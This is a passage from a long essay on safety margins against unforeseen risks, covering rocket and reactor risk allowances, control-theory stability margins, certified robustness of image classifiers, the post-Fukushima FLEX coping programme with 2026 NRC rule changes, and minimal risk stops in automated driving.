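Other records gave similar ratios. Nineteen launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998 failed in about 28 per cent of their first five launches but in 7 per cent of all launches, a ratio of 4. The ratio of total to known risk at the start was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed hastily, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, which inherited a design whose early faults were already known. For nuclear power, Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000. The first full risk study, in 1975, had predicted one in 20,000.

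The reactor figure is the least reliable. It is based on only three accidents, so chance alone gives the true ratio a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 12. The figure also compares reactors worldwide with a prediction for American ones. The rocket ratios are more reliable, but they depend on how one defines the initial failure rate. Benjamin and colleagues used the number of launches it took to produce ten failures, and other researchers who analysed the same data differently found both higher and lower rates.

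These cases yielded rough guidelines for the allowance a new system should carry, defined as the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk.

| Allowance | Kind of programme | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
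| About 2 | Moderate time pressure with cost level with safety, or new technology under greater pressure with safety first | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule level with safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | New technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

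They regard 4 as typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. If the highest tolerable chance of loss is 1 in 100, an allowance of 4 means the known risks can make up only a fifth of that, or 1 in 500. They say that without an allowance, decision makers in effect assume that the risks missing from the model are small.

A thicker beam holds up an unforeseen load, but a stricter limit on calculated risk makes engineers reduce the risks they know about. Whether this also reduces unforeseen risks depends on how they do it, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. After Columbia, NASA began to photograph the shuttle in orbit for damage, so that astronauts could repair it. The inspection was a response to damage from foam, but it would also reveal a hole made by a micrometeoroid. If engineers instead met the 1 in 500 limit by fitting better seals to the rocket boosters, the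 calculated risk would fall just as much, but the foam would be as dangerous as before.

Before both space shuttle accidents, people at NASA knew about the risks that caused them, that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but these risks were underestimated. A safety margin covers risks that an analysis underestimates as well as those it omits, which is useful because nobody can tell beforehand which of these errors an analysis contains.

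### Margins in feedback control

Control engineers have the most exact version of a safety margin against the unknown. A feedback controller measures what a machine does, compares that with what the machine should do, and corrects the difference. Engineers design the controller from a mathematical model, but the real machine always differs from the model. An arm that the model treats as rigid may flex, a valve may stick, or a signal may arrive late. These discrepancies can feed back through the controller and grow with each pass until the machine oscillates out of control.

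The *gain* of a component is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. Under the *small-gain condition*, a loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. Suppose the modelled system with its controller has a gain of 2, and everything left out of the model has a gain of 0.4. A disturbance of size 1 grows to at most 2 in the system, and the unmodelled part then reduces it to at most 0.8. The next pass leaves at most 0.64, then 0.51, and the total effect is at most 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the original disturbance. The system therefore tolerates any unmodelled behaviour with a gain below 0.5, whatever its source, even if it is nonlinear or changes over time.

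The engineer still needs to know that the discrepancy's gain is below 0.5, and the evidence usually comes from tests under conditions that somebody thought of. The discrepancy must also enter the loop at the point the analysis assumes.

An optimal controller does not necessarily have a safety margin. In the 1960s and 1970s, many control theorists favoured the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimises a weighted average of the machine's deviations and the control effort. It uses a model-based filter to estimate the machine's state from noisy measurements. Researchers had shown that a simpler version, which measures the whole state directly, always has a comfortable margin. For example, it stays stable if the machine's response to commands falls to half its modelled strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that adding the filter removes this guarantee.

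Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let *m* be the real strength of the machine's response divided by the modelled strength, so *m* = 1 when the model is exact. The loop can be stable only if *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The designer chooses *q*, the weight put on deviations, and *σ*, the assumed intensity of random disturbances. With *q* and *σ* both equal to 1, *df* is about 18, and a response 6 per cent stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 10,000, an excess of one part in 10,000 is enough. Increasing *q* and *σ* can make the margin as small as one likes, yet Doyle remarks that control engineers had often treated this as a way to make their systems less sensitive.

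The LQG controller is provably the best one for its model, but the machine may still go out of control because of an error in the model too small to measure. Proofs of safety for AI systems are also relative to a model. Doyle concluded that designers had to test the margins of each design, and theorists later developed methods that make tolerance of unmodelled behaviour part of the objective from the start.

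### Certified radii for neural networks

An image classifier can give a different answer after a change to the picture that no person would notice. For a particular input, researchers compute a *certified robustness radius*, a distance from that input within which they can prove that the network's answer stays the same.

One way to calculate the radius resembles the small-gain argument. Suppose the network scores "pedestrian" 3 points above the next-highest label, and the researchers can prove that no score changes by more than 2 points when the input moves by one unit. The gap can then close by at most 4 points per unit, so the answer cannot change within 3/4 = 0.75 units.

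For large networks, provable limits of this kind tend to be too loose to be useful. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and taking a vote on the answers. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound for it. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the noisy copies receives the winning label, the radius is at least *σ* times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to *p* on the bell curve. That number is equivalent to the reliability index. With *σ* = 0.5 and 97.7 per cent of the votes, the index is 2 and the radius is 1. Because researchers estimate *p* from a sample, the certificate holds with a confidence they choose, such as 99.9 per cent.

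On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier gave correct predictions, certified at a radius of 0.5, for 49 per cent of the test images. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by putting an image denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier.

A radius of 0.5 is small in practical terms. Researchers measure the distance by squaring the change in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adding the squares and taking the square root. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so if the change is spread evenly, each can move by only about a third of one step on a 256-step brightness scale. Dimming a mid-grey photograph by 1 per cent moves it nearly 2 units. The network may well still give the right answer for the dimmed photograph, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

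Like the beam's margin, the certificate covers every alteration within its radius, deliberate or accidental, without anyone having to list them, but it does not cover larger ones. Fog, a new camera angle or an object absent from the training data usually changes the picture by much more than that radius. The certificate also does not show that the network's answer is correct. A network that labels a white lorry as cloud can have a large certified radius around that mistake.

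### Cliff edges

What happens just beyond a margin matters as much as its size. An overloaded steel beam may sag for some time before it breaks, and people may notice. With a flood wall there is no such warning. Water 10 centimetres below the top does no harm, but if it rises another 20 centimetres it can pour into a basement and disable every generator there.

In nuclear engineering, the IAEA defines a cliff edge effect as severely abnormal conditions that occur when a small deviation in a parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. Doyle's controller has a cliff edge where its response becomes slightly too strong, and a classifier has one wherever its label changes.

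Near a cliff edge, an average or a factor can be misleading, because it can be generous at the expected load even when a load slightly above the design value would cause a disaster. A 2021 IAEA safety guide therefore counts the avoidance of cliff edges as part of an adequate margin against external hazards such as floods. Under the guide, analysts should use best estimates to find the values at which a cliff edge occurs and show that the plant has an adequate margin to them. They can estimate the load at which a safety function would fail, which also reveals the weakest parts. Or they can identify a load at which they have high confidence that the function would survive and that a slightly greater load would not cause a cliff edge. The agency asks for a further margin on the equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large or early release of radioactive material.

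Designers can also limit the damage when a margin is exceeded. Watertight doors or a generator on higher ground keep a plant from losing everything once water comes over the wall. Fukushima Daiichi suffered that kind of loss when the tsunami exceeded the plant's design height.

Analysts find cliff edges only along the parameters they vary. If they raise the water level step by step in a calculation, they will find the height at which the generators flood, but they will not learn how many jellyfish it takes to block the cooling-water intake unless someone thinks to vary that number too.

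## Portable coping equipment after Fukushima

If a nuclear plant can keep its fuel cool with its cooling-water intake blocked, engineers do not need to work out how many jellyfish would block the intake. American plants have aimed for that ability since the Fukushima Daiichi accident, under a programme called FLEX ("diverse and flexible coping strategies"). Each plant keeps portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, and its crew has instructions for using them if normal power and cooling are lost.

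### What failed at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the Japanese coast caused 11 reactors at four sites to shut down automatically, according to NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). Three of them were at Fukushima Daiichi, where the other three were already out of service for maintenance. The plant was originally designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its owner had later raised the estimate to about 6 metres. The wave that reached the plant was more than 14 metres high.

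The flood disabled nearly all the emergency generators and also reached the switchboards that distribute electricity around the site, so a new generator alone would not have been enough. Without power, the crews lost most of their ways to cool the fuel, and three reactors suffered core damage. The pools that store spent fuel also lost their cooling, but they held enough water to protect the fuel until cooling was restored.

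A reactor that has shut down needs a fairly modest flow of water to carry off the heat from radioactive decay in its fuel. One hour after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off roughly 40 megawatts, and after a day roughly 15 megawatts. Heating a kilogram of cold water and boiling it away absorbs about 2.6 megajoules, so removing the heat takes about 920 litres a minute after an hour and about 350 after a day.

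A fire engine can pump more than that, and workers at Fukushima used fire engines to inject seawater. But they had to improvise in the dark among debris, high pressure inside the reactors kept the water out, and hydrogen explosions wrecked hoses and cables they had laid. Under FLEX, plants prepare the equipment, connections and instructions beforehand.

### From large fires to a permanent rule

American plants had some portable equipment before Fukushima. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required them to prepare for explosions or fires that destroy a large area of the plant, such as an airliner crash could cause. Operators acquired portable pumps and wrote guidelines for cooling the fuel with whatever equipment remained. According to NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2017), FLEX expands on that work, which dealt with only a limited set of events beyond the design basis.

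Four months after Fukushima, an NRC task force concluded that American plants posed no imminent risk but recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. The industry proposed FLEX in December 2011. On 12 March 2012, the NRC issued order EA-12-049, which required every plant to be able to cool its fuel and protect its containment indefinitely without its installed AC power sources.

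The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote a guide to meeting the order, NEI 12-06, and the NRC endorsed the first version that August with some clarifications. In 2019, the NRC made the order a permanent regulation, section 50.155. It estimated the extra cost at only about $110,000 per site, because the plants had already done most of the work under the order.

### An assumed event without a cause

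A design basis is a list of events, but FLEX planners start from what the plant has lost. "No specific initiating event is used", according to NEI's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2016). They assume instead that three things have happened at every reactor on the site at once:

- The connection to the electricity grid has failed, with no prospect of an early return.
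- Every permanently installed emergency generator has failed too.
- The pumps that normally draw cooling water from the sea, a river or a lake have stopped, although the water itself is still there.

The assumption applies even where the plant's equipment makes it look unlikely. One question in NRC's *FLEX Guidance Inquiry Form*, a set of questions and answers about the guide, concerns a plant whose intake pump has its own diesel engine and would therefore keep running in a blackout. The answer is that planners must still count the pump as lost.

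The crew then has to maintain three functions: cooling the reactor core, keeping the containment intact, and cooling the spent fuel. These resemble the safety functions in the symptom-based procedures that plants adopted after Three Mile Island. The crew still follows those procedures during an emergency, and they direct the crew to the separate FLEX instructions when portable equipment would help.

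NEI chose the loss of power and cooling water because these consequences of extreme events matter most for reactor safety. Earlier studies of earthquakes beyond the design basis had found that a long loss of alternating current was a dominant contributor to the risk. Planners therefore used a list of causes to decide what to prepare for, but NEI points out that a plant can use the same strategies for the same losses whatever caused them.

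### Three phases and a spare set

| Phase | What keeps the fuel cool | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Installed equipment | Steam-driven pumps, batteries and water tanks | From the start, for as long as each plant's analysis supports |
| Portable equipment on site | Towed pumps and generators, hoses and cables | Together with installed equipment, at least the first 24 hours |
| Supplies from elsewhere | More pumps and generators, fuel and water | Continuous supply expected by 72 hours |

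In the pressurised water reactor, the most common American design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to large boilers called steam generators. After the power fails, a pump driven by steam from the boilers keeps supplying them with water, and the escaping steam carries the heat away. Batteries power the instruments and controls. To make the batteries last, operators switch off everything nonessential, leaving only one set of the instruments they need.

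Meanwhile, others fetch the portable equipment. The portable pump delivers water at low pressure, so the operators first release steam to lower the pressure in the boilers. NEI gives 200 US gallons a minute, or about 760 litres, as an example of the required flow. For the 3,000-megawatt reactor, that is too little an hour after shutdown and about twice what it needs after a day, so the steam-driven pump has to run first. A portable generator recharges the batteries, and another hose can top up the spent-fuel pool.

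Under the N+1 rule, a site must normally have equipment for one more reactor than it has, so a site with two reactors needs three portable pumps and three sets of power supplies. Spare hose and cable need only equal either 10 per cent of the total length or the longest single run. Each pump needs a main connection point and an alternative one. A site can be without its spare equipment for 90 days, but if it can no longer supply all its reactors, staff must start to correct this within 72 hours.

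The off-site stores follow a similar rule, holding enough equipment for four reactors at once, plus a fifth set in case one set is out of order. NEI assumes that access to the site will be nearly normal again within 24 hours, and therefore does not expect plants to plan in detail for anything after 72 hours. That assumption is optimistic for a large earthquake, because NEI's own table of hazards lists widespread damage to infrastructure and competing demands for national resources among the likely effects.

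### Where the list of hazards comes back

FLEX does well on the first half of the test for cause-independence. If a plant lost power because of a grid failure and a broken control system instead of a tsunami, the crew would see the same losses and take the same steps.

Those steps may not work if the cause has also damaged the portable equipment or blocked its route. NEI therefore checks storage and transport against five classes of hazard: earthquakes, floods, high winds, snow and extreme cold, and extreme heat.

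Much of the checking concerns specific hazards. Plants roughly north of the 35th parallel, outside Arizona and Southern California, must be able to clear extreme snowfall from the route. Plants must allow for ice if they are in regions where a database of ice storms from 1959 to 1995 shows serious damage to power lines. A site defined as "dry" in its safety documents can skip the flood evaluation.

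NEI derived the five classes from 42 external hazards in an American standard for risk assessment. It removed 18 of them, including landslides, sinkholes, toxic gas and ship collisions, because it judged them irrelevant, insignificant or already covered by other rules. Jellyfish fall under "biological events", which stayed on the list because they can block the cooling water.

Solar storms, which can disable a power grid by inducing currents in its long lines, were not among the 42 hazards. NEI mentions them in a footnote, where it argues that they would not harm the plant's own safety equipment and would not change the approach. The plants had still prepared for the loss of the grid, because their preparations did not depend on its cause. The off-site phase is more doubtful, since a solar storm can black out a whole region and the stores can supply only four reactors at a time.

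Volcanic eruptions are on the list, and NEI concluded that the basic plan covers them because ash does not seriously threaten the plant's buildings and the equipment inside. But a portable diesel engine runs outdoors and draws in large amounts of air. Heavy ash could clog its filters, and a plant will have spare filters ready only if somebody there has thought of ash.

### How high to put the store

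*Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (eCFR, section 50.155, as of July 2026) requires plants to reasonably protect the portable equipment only from natural phenomena "equivalent in magnitude" to those in the design basis, even though the equipment is meant to help in events that exceed the design basis.

If a plant is built to withstand a 6-metre flood and keeps its portable pumps in a building that stays dry only up to that height, a 7-metre flood could disable both the emergency generators and the pumps meant to make up for their loss. Keeping the pumps on higher ground would avoid this, but the regulation does not require it.

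The gap is smaller for some hazards. A towed generator built for construction sites will probably survive an earthquake that brings down a power line, and NEI treats such equipment as rugged enough. Some floods come with days of warning, so staff can shut down the reactor and move equipment before the water arrives. NEI also lets plants keep several sets in different places, so that no single event is likely to destroy them all. These measures work less well against a sudden flood that covers the whole site.

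In March 2012, the NRC also asked plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods, and the results were sometimes worse than the design basis. Plants had first designed their FLEX strategies for the old figures, so they had to check them against the new ones. According to the NRC, its commissioners agreed in 2015 that plants needed to address the recalculated floods, and that some might need plans written for a particular flood.

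These special plans were a sensible response, but also a step backward. A general plan was no longer enough for a flood that could swamp most of the site, so the engineers went back to preparing for a specific event.

The 2019 regulation did not require every plant to protect against the recalculated hazards, and the commissioners split three to two over this. Jeff Baran, who dissented, objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier, when the science was less advanced. The majority preferred to deal with new information plant by plant, which can work well at each site if the NRC follows up. Baran had the stronger case on the regulation itself, because portable equipment is of little use if a larger flood than expected destroys the building where it is stored.

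### The state the plant is assumed to be in

FLEX also depends on the condition of the plant when the event begins. The planners assume that:

- the control rods have gone in and stopped the nuclear reaction;
- the valves that release steam work normally;
- the batteries hold their usual charge, and the crew can still use the electrical distribution system;
- tanks and pipes built to withstand the hazard in question still hold their water;
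- the spent-fuel pool has not cracked;
- nothing else breaks independently, and nobody attacks the site.

The floodwater at Fukushima reached the distribution system, so the accident that prompted the programme does not fit this list. An American plant in the same situation would be outside its own plan's assumptions. It might still manage, since it would have portable generators, trained staff and two possible connection points, but no analysis would show that these were enough.

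Planners can also base their calculations on the batteries' normal capacity and the amount of water a tank usually holds, even if the plant's operating rules allow less of either. These assumptions are realistic on most days, but they remove a margin that would help when conditions are worse than usual.

The most important assumption is probably that the steam-driven pump works. NEI stresses that getting it or an equivalent system running in the first 30 to 60 minutes greatly reduces the risk of core damage. The towed pump cannot do this because it takes time to connect and works only once the pressure has fallen. If the event that cut the power also damaged the steam-driven pump or its water supply, the crew loses the time it needs to set up the other phases.

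To make the steam-driven pump more dependable, crews practise starting it by hand, without electrical controls, and can bypass some of its automatic shutdowns. The pump also suits the task because the fuel's own heat makes the steam that drives it. One of these pumps at Fukushima ran for nearly three days after the reactor had lost its battery power. But when it stopped, the workers could not get enough water into the reactor in time, and the fuel melted.

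Plants already shut down for refuelling need a different approach, because a reactor with its lid off makes no steam to drive a pump. NEI did not design the strategies explicitly for this period, which it says generally takes up less than 10 per cent of a plant's operating cycle. It asks plants to have suitable connections and a pump of the right size, and to keep the equipment ready or set it up beforehand where a loss of cooling would soon make an area inaccessible.

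None of these assumptions concerns the weather or the sea. A planner can check them by walking round the plant, without having to imagine every possible cause. But a cause that nobody thought of can still make one of them false.

### What the tests show

Portable equipment is idle most of the time, so there is little evidence of how reliable it is. Staff test each pump or generator occasionally and rarely run it for more than an hour, but in an emergency it might have to run for a day or more.

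Suppose a plant has started its portable pumps 40 times without a failure. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) includes a common statistical method that begins with a deliberately vague assumption about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. The estimated chance that a pump fails to start is the number of failures plus a half, divided by the number of starts plus one. Here that is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. But the true value has a 90 per cent probability of lying between about 1 in 20,000 and nearly 1 in 20.

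By the same method, after *T* hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next *t* hours is 1 − √(*T*/(*T* + *t*)). With 40 hours of tests and a 24-hour emergency, the chance is about 21 per cent. It is this high because 40 hours of trouble-free running is weak evidence about a whole day, and it does not show that the pumps are bad.

Plants can improve the estimate by pooling their data. If 100 plants had the same record, together they would have 4,000 hours without a failure, and the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Owners of pressurised water reactors began such a project in 2017 because each plant had based its risk assessment only on its own results, which were too sparse. Degonish set out to provide shared failure rates for the whole American industry.

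Pooling data works only if the machines are similar, and even the pooled data were sparse. The data for one type of pump came from two machines at a single site. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reviewed the statistics for the NRC in *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*. After an audit, the analysts merged their 16 types of component into five broad groups, including portable diesel generators and diesel-driven pumps. This gave each group more data but mixed machines that may fail for different reasons.

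More one-hour tests would not show whether a pump can run for much longer. The formula assumes that a pump is as likely to fail in its twentieth hour as in its first, but a pump that overheats after six hours would pass any number of one-hour tests, no matter how many plants ran them. A few 24-hour runs would be more informative than hundreds of short ones, although they would also wear out the equipment and take up staff time.

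There is even less evidence about how reliably people would deploy the equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, reviewed how to include FLEX in risk assessments and singled out human reliability and equipment data as the two areas that needed more research. During an emergency, people have to decide that the power will not return soon, tow heavy machines past debris and connect them, possibly at night and in protective clothing.

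Plants use walk-throughs and drills to check that the work is feasible, and they must show that it fits the time available. But crews can simulate debris clearing in the drills instead of doing it. NEI does not ask plants to upgrade their control-room simulators for FLEX training, and it warns against giving such training undue weight over other subjects. The staffing plans cautiously start from the smallest permitted shift, but they assume that everybody on site can work. Under the NRC answers, a plant need not allow for staff injured by the event, although an earthquake strong enough to disable every generator would probably hurt some of them.

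### Credit for equipment that stands idle

Plant owners pay to buy and maintain the equipment, and they would like more benefit from it. *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* examines ways to use it in normal operation and to lower operating and maintenance costs without affecting safety. Owners have also written guidance for using it when an installed machine is degraded or out of service.

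If analysts include the portable pumps in a plant's risk assessment, the calculated frequency of core damage falls, and the operator may be able to justify changes elsewhere in the plant. This is reasonable up to a point, because the pumps do reduce the risk from a blackout. People are also likely to maintain equipment better and find its faults sooner if they use it regularly.

The problem is the same as with trimming a beam's spare strength to fit the calculated loads. If an operator uses the lower risk figure to justify less protection somewhere else, the total risk from known events may stay the same, while the reserve for unknown ones shrinks. A portable pump can also do only one job at a time. If it is already replacing a broken installed pump when the whole site loses power, the crew has to manage without it or fetch the spare.

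Giving portable equipment credit in a risk assessment would also mean relying on the assessment's weakest numbers, the failure rates of seldom-used machines and the performance of tired people. Plants would be safer treating the equipment as an addition to their defences until they have longer tests and better evidence from drills.

### The proposed line around the design basis

Section 50.155 was still in force in July 2026, but the NRC was revising many of the rules around it. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported on a 553-page proposal at the start of that month. The proposal follows a May 2025 order in which President Trump told the agency to adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks".

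The NRC's proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the regulations. A draft guide would set fixed, data-based thresholds for sorting events into these categories and explain how thoroughly applicants must analyse each. It would also clarify how applicants choose the design-basis values for a new plant, such as the size of flood it must withstand.

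With fixed thresholds, applicants would know beforehand which events they must design for, and reviewers could not keep adding remote possibilities. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

When an event moves out of the design basis, a plant has fewer permanent defences against it and relies more on pumps and generators that people have to fetch. Section 50.155 requires this portable equipment to be protected only against design-basis phenomena, so a new plant with a smaller design-basis flood could also keep its portable pumps in a less protected building. The permanent defences and the portable pumps would then both be weaker against the same flood, unless the NRC also changed the storage standard.

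Thresholds based on how often an event is likely to happen cannot account for events that nobody has listed. FLEX avoids this problem because planners assume that the plant has lost power. It would be a mistake to excuse a plant from preparing for this because the calculated frequency of such a loss is low.

The package would also let operators use risk calculations to show that a plant change increases risk no more than minimally, which is one of the tests for making a change without the NRC's prior approval. If the calculations credit portable equipment, its uncertain failure rates could influence changes that the NRC never reviews in advance.

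These were still proposals in the autumn. In October, the NRC completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the president's order.

### The aircraft impact rule

A separate decision shows how far regulators can rely on coping equipment instead of a stronger design. Since 2009, applicants for new reactors have had to assess the effects of a large airliner hitting the plant. They must show that, with little operator action, the core would stay cool or the containment intact, and the spent fuel would also be safe. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) ends this requirement on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it after another round of public comment.

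The NRC argues for ending the aircraft impact assessment requirement partly because it adopted the requirement as an extra safety measure and never regarded it as necessary for adequate protection, the legal minimum. It also says that airports and cockpits are more secure than they used to be. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026) that with many new designs in development, the benefit no longer outweighs the cost. The agency also argues that other rules cover the danger, particularly the part of section 50.155 that came from the measures adopted after 2001.

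Some commenters on the plan objected to this last argument. They wrote that section 50.155 deals with natural phenomena, and with the response after an event instead of the reactor's initial design. NRC staff correctly rejected the first objection, because one paragraph of the section covers large fires and explosions from any source, including aircraft. On the second, they agreed that the two rules have somewhat different objectives, since designers meet the older rule by building a plant that can withstand the impact with less operator action, while plants meet section 50.155 by preparing people to respond.

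That difference matters more than the NRC's reply suggests. A thick wall protects a reactor whether or not anyone is available to act, but a portable pump needs a route to the reactor, a working connection and a crew. The crash of an airliner full of fuel could remove all three. Section 50.155 also sets standards for the capacity and protection of equipment in the strategies against natural phenomena, but not in those against large fires and explosions.

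Section 50.155 is a weak reason for dropping the aircraft requirement. Regulators introduced coping equipment as an extra layer in case the others failed, and it can't serve that purpose if it is used to justify removing one of them. The decision may still be right on other grounds. If an attack by airliner has become very unlikely, a costly design requirement may no longer be worth keeping, and applicants must still assess accidental crashes when they choose a site. Operators of existing plants keep their aircraft analyses, although the NRC accepts that some could later alter the related features under its ordinary rules for changes.

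## The minimal risk condition in automated driving

A driverless car has no crew to bring in equipment or follow a procedure, so its main fallback when something goes wrong is to stop. Engineers call the stopped state the minimal risk condition, and the braking and steering that lead to it the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The SAE standard J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be high. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may have reached a minimal risk condition and still be in serious danger. For this reason, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) avoid calling it a safe condition in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on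 Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

### Who stops the car, and where it ends up

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives or constantly supervises. At level 3, the system drives, but a person has to be ready to take over on request. That person is ultimately responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition, although the system may stop the car if they do not respond. At levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach that condition without a person's help, so a taxi with an empty driver's seat has to be at least level 4. A level 4 system is limited to its operating domain, while a level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

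ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets minimum requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre in light vehicles. The simplest type is the straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes and stays stable. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to follow its lane. A road-shoulder stop takes it out of traffic. The vehicle may change from one type of stop to another partway through.

The choice matters on a bend. If the shuttle brakes from 25 mph at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it travels about 21 metres before it stops. If it goes straight where the road curves with a radius of 50 metres, it ends up about 4 metres to the side of its proper path, which could put it in the oncoming lane or on the pavement.

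ISO describes the manoeuvre as the safest achievable stop, which is often not the quickest. It may break traffic rules, for example by leaving the car in a lane, and once it has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation by itself. A temporary stop does not count if the system can still drive and remains in its operating domain. If the driving system is too badly damaged to perform the manoeuvre, a simpler function is supposed to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy.

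### Smith's objection to the term

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition is too loose to constrain manufacturers. Under the standard, it varies with the type of failure, the operating domain and road conditions. If it is simply the best state a given system can reach, then any system that stops at all reaches it. A car built to stop only in its current lane would reach its minimal risk condition by blocking the lane, and could therefore qualify as level 4. But a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to take over has long been the standard example of level 3.

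He proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is what the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including those of its driving system. The *expected* condition is what it should reach given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the limits of the driving system. Unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it, the expected condition is a stop outside the lanes in use.

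If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, neither a human nor an automated driver can get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be mechanically able to reach the shoulder while the driving system cannot detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the attainable condition, but stopping on the shoulder is the expected one, so the driving system has failed. Smith adds that such a failure may be acceptable, since no design is perfect.

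He concedes that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, particularly when a manufacturer designs both together. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Still, the proposal seems right, because without a standard that doesn't depend on the system's own abilities, a worse system has an easier target. For example, a car without backup power would have less to achieve after a power failure than a car with it.

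Smith had also suggested ranking the possible stopping places. His list starts with stopping on the spot and runs through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park and the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The last would suit a passenger who has fallen ill. Places later in the list generally require more of a vehicle that has just developed a problem.

| Stopping place | What the vehicle has to do | Danger that remains |
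|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brake, and steer if the road bends | Traffic behind has to stop or swerve |
| Narrow shoulder | Find a clear gap and leave the lane | Vehicles pass very close |
| Wide shoulder | The same, on a road that has one | Rejoining fast traffic later |
| Car park | Keep driving until it reaches one | The fault may get worse on the way |

### One response to many causes

The manoeuvre looks like a good example of a cause-independent measure. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for starting it, including a software error, loss of the power supply, a long break in the radio link, flash ice, fog banks, passengers who interfere with the car, and the edge of the operating domain. One group covers things the designers did not consider, including combinations of events that nobody imagined. In each case the car slows down and stops in the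 best place it can find.

ISO's standard does not cover the decision to start the manoeuvre because, ISO explains, the possible causes are numerous and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. That is reasonable for a standard about how to stop, since stopping well does not depend on a complete list of reasons for stopping. But the manufacturer still has to build a trigger, and a car cannot stop for a danger that its instruments do not detect.

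Kröger and Brettin used two brainstorming sessions, with no more than eight people, to work out what might happen next for five of the reasons. In most of the sequences, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and come to a stop. In some, it would have broken traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits by driving on. The participants had to make many assumptions to keep the number of sequences manageable, so the exercise can identify ways a stop could go wrong but not how often they occur.

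The cause of the stop matters again when the car has to move. Under the European rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator on board or working remotely, confirm that the cause is no longer present. This is simple enough for a cause listed in advance, such as heavy rain. If the car stopped for a reason nobody understands, the operator has to identify the cause before confirming that it is gone.

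Kröger and Brettin give the operator three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place. The right choice depends on what went wrong. If the rain has ended, a car on a motorway shoulder may be able to rejoin traffic, although accelerating into fast traffic can be more dangerous than waiting. If the steering is faulty, limping to the shoulder could leave the car across the next lane. The operator relies mainly on information from the car, which may have stopped because its sensors or radio failed.

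National rules differ on who may get a stopped car moving again. In Germany, the remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the driving system proposes, or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the system cannot leave the stop by itself, only a driver on the spot may move the car. The Swiss rule guards against a remote operator's mistakes, but the car blocks the road until a driver arrives. A car stopped in a traffic lane becomes a hazard to others within seconds, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait for its engineers to find the fault.

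### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

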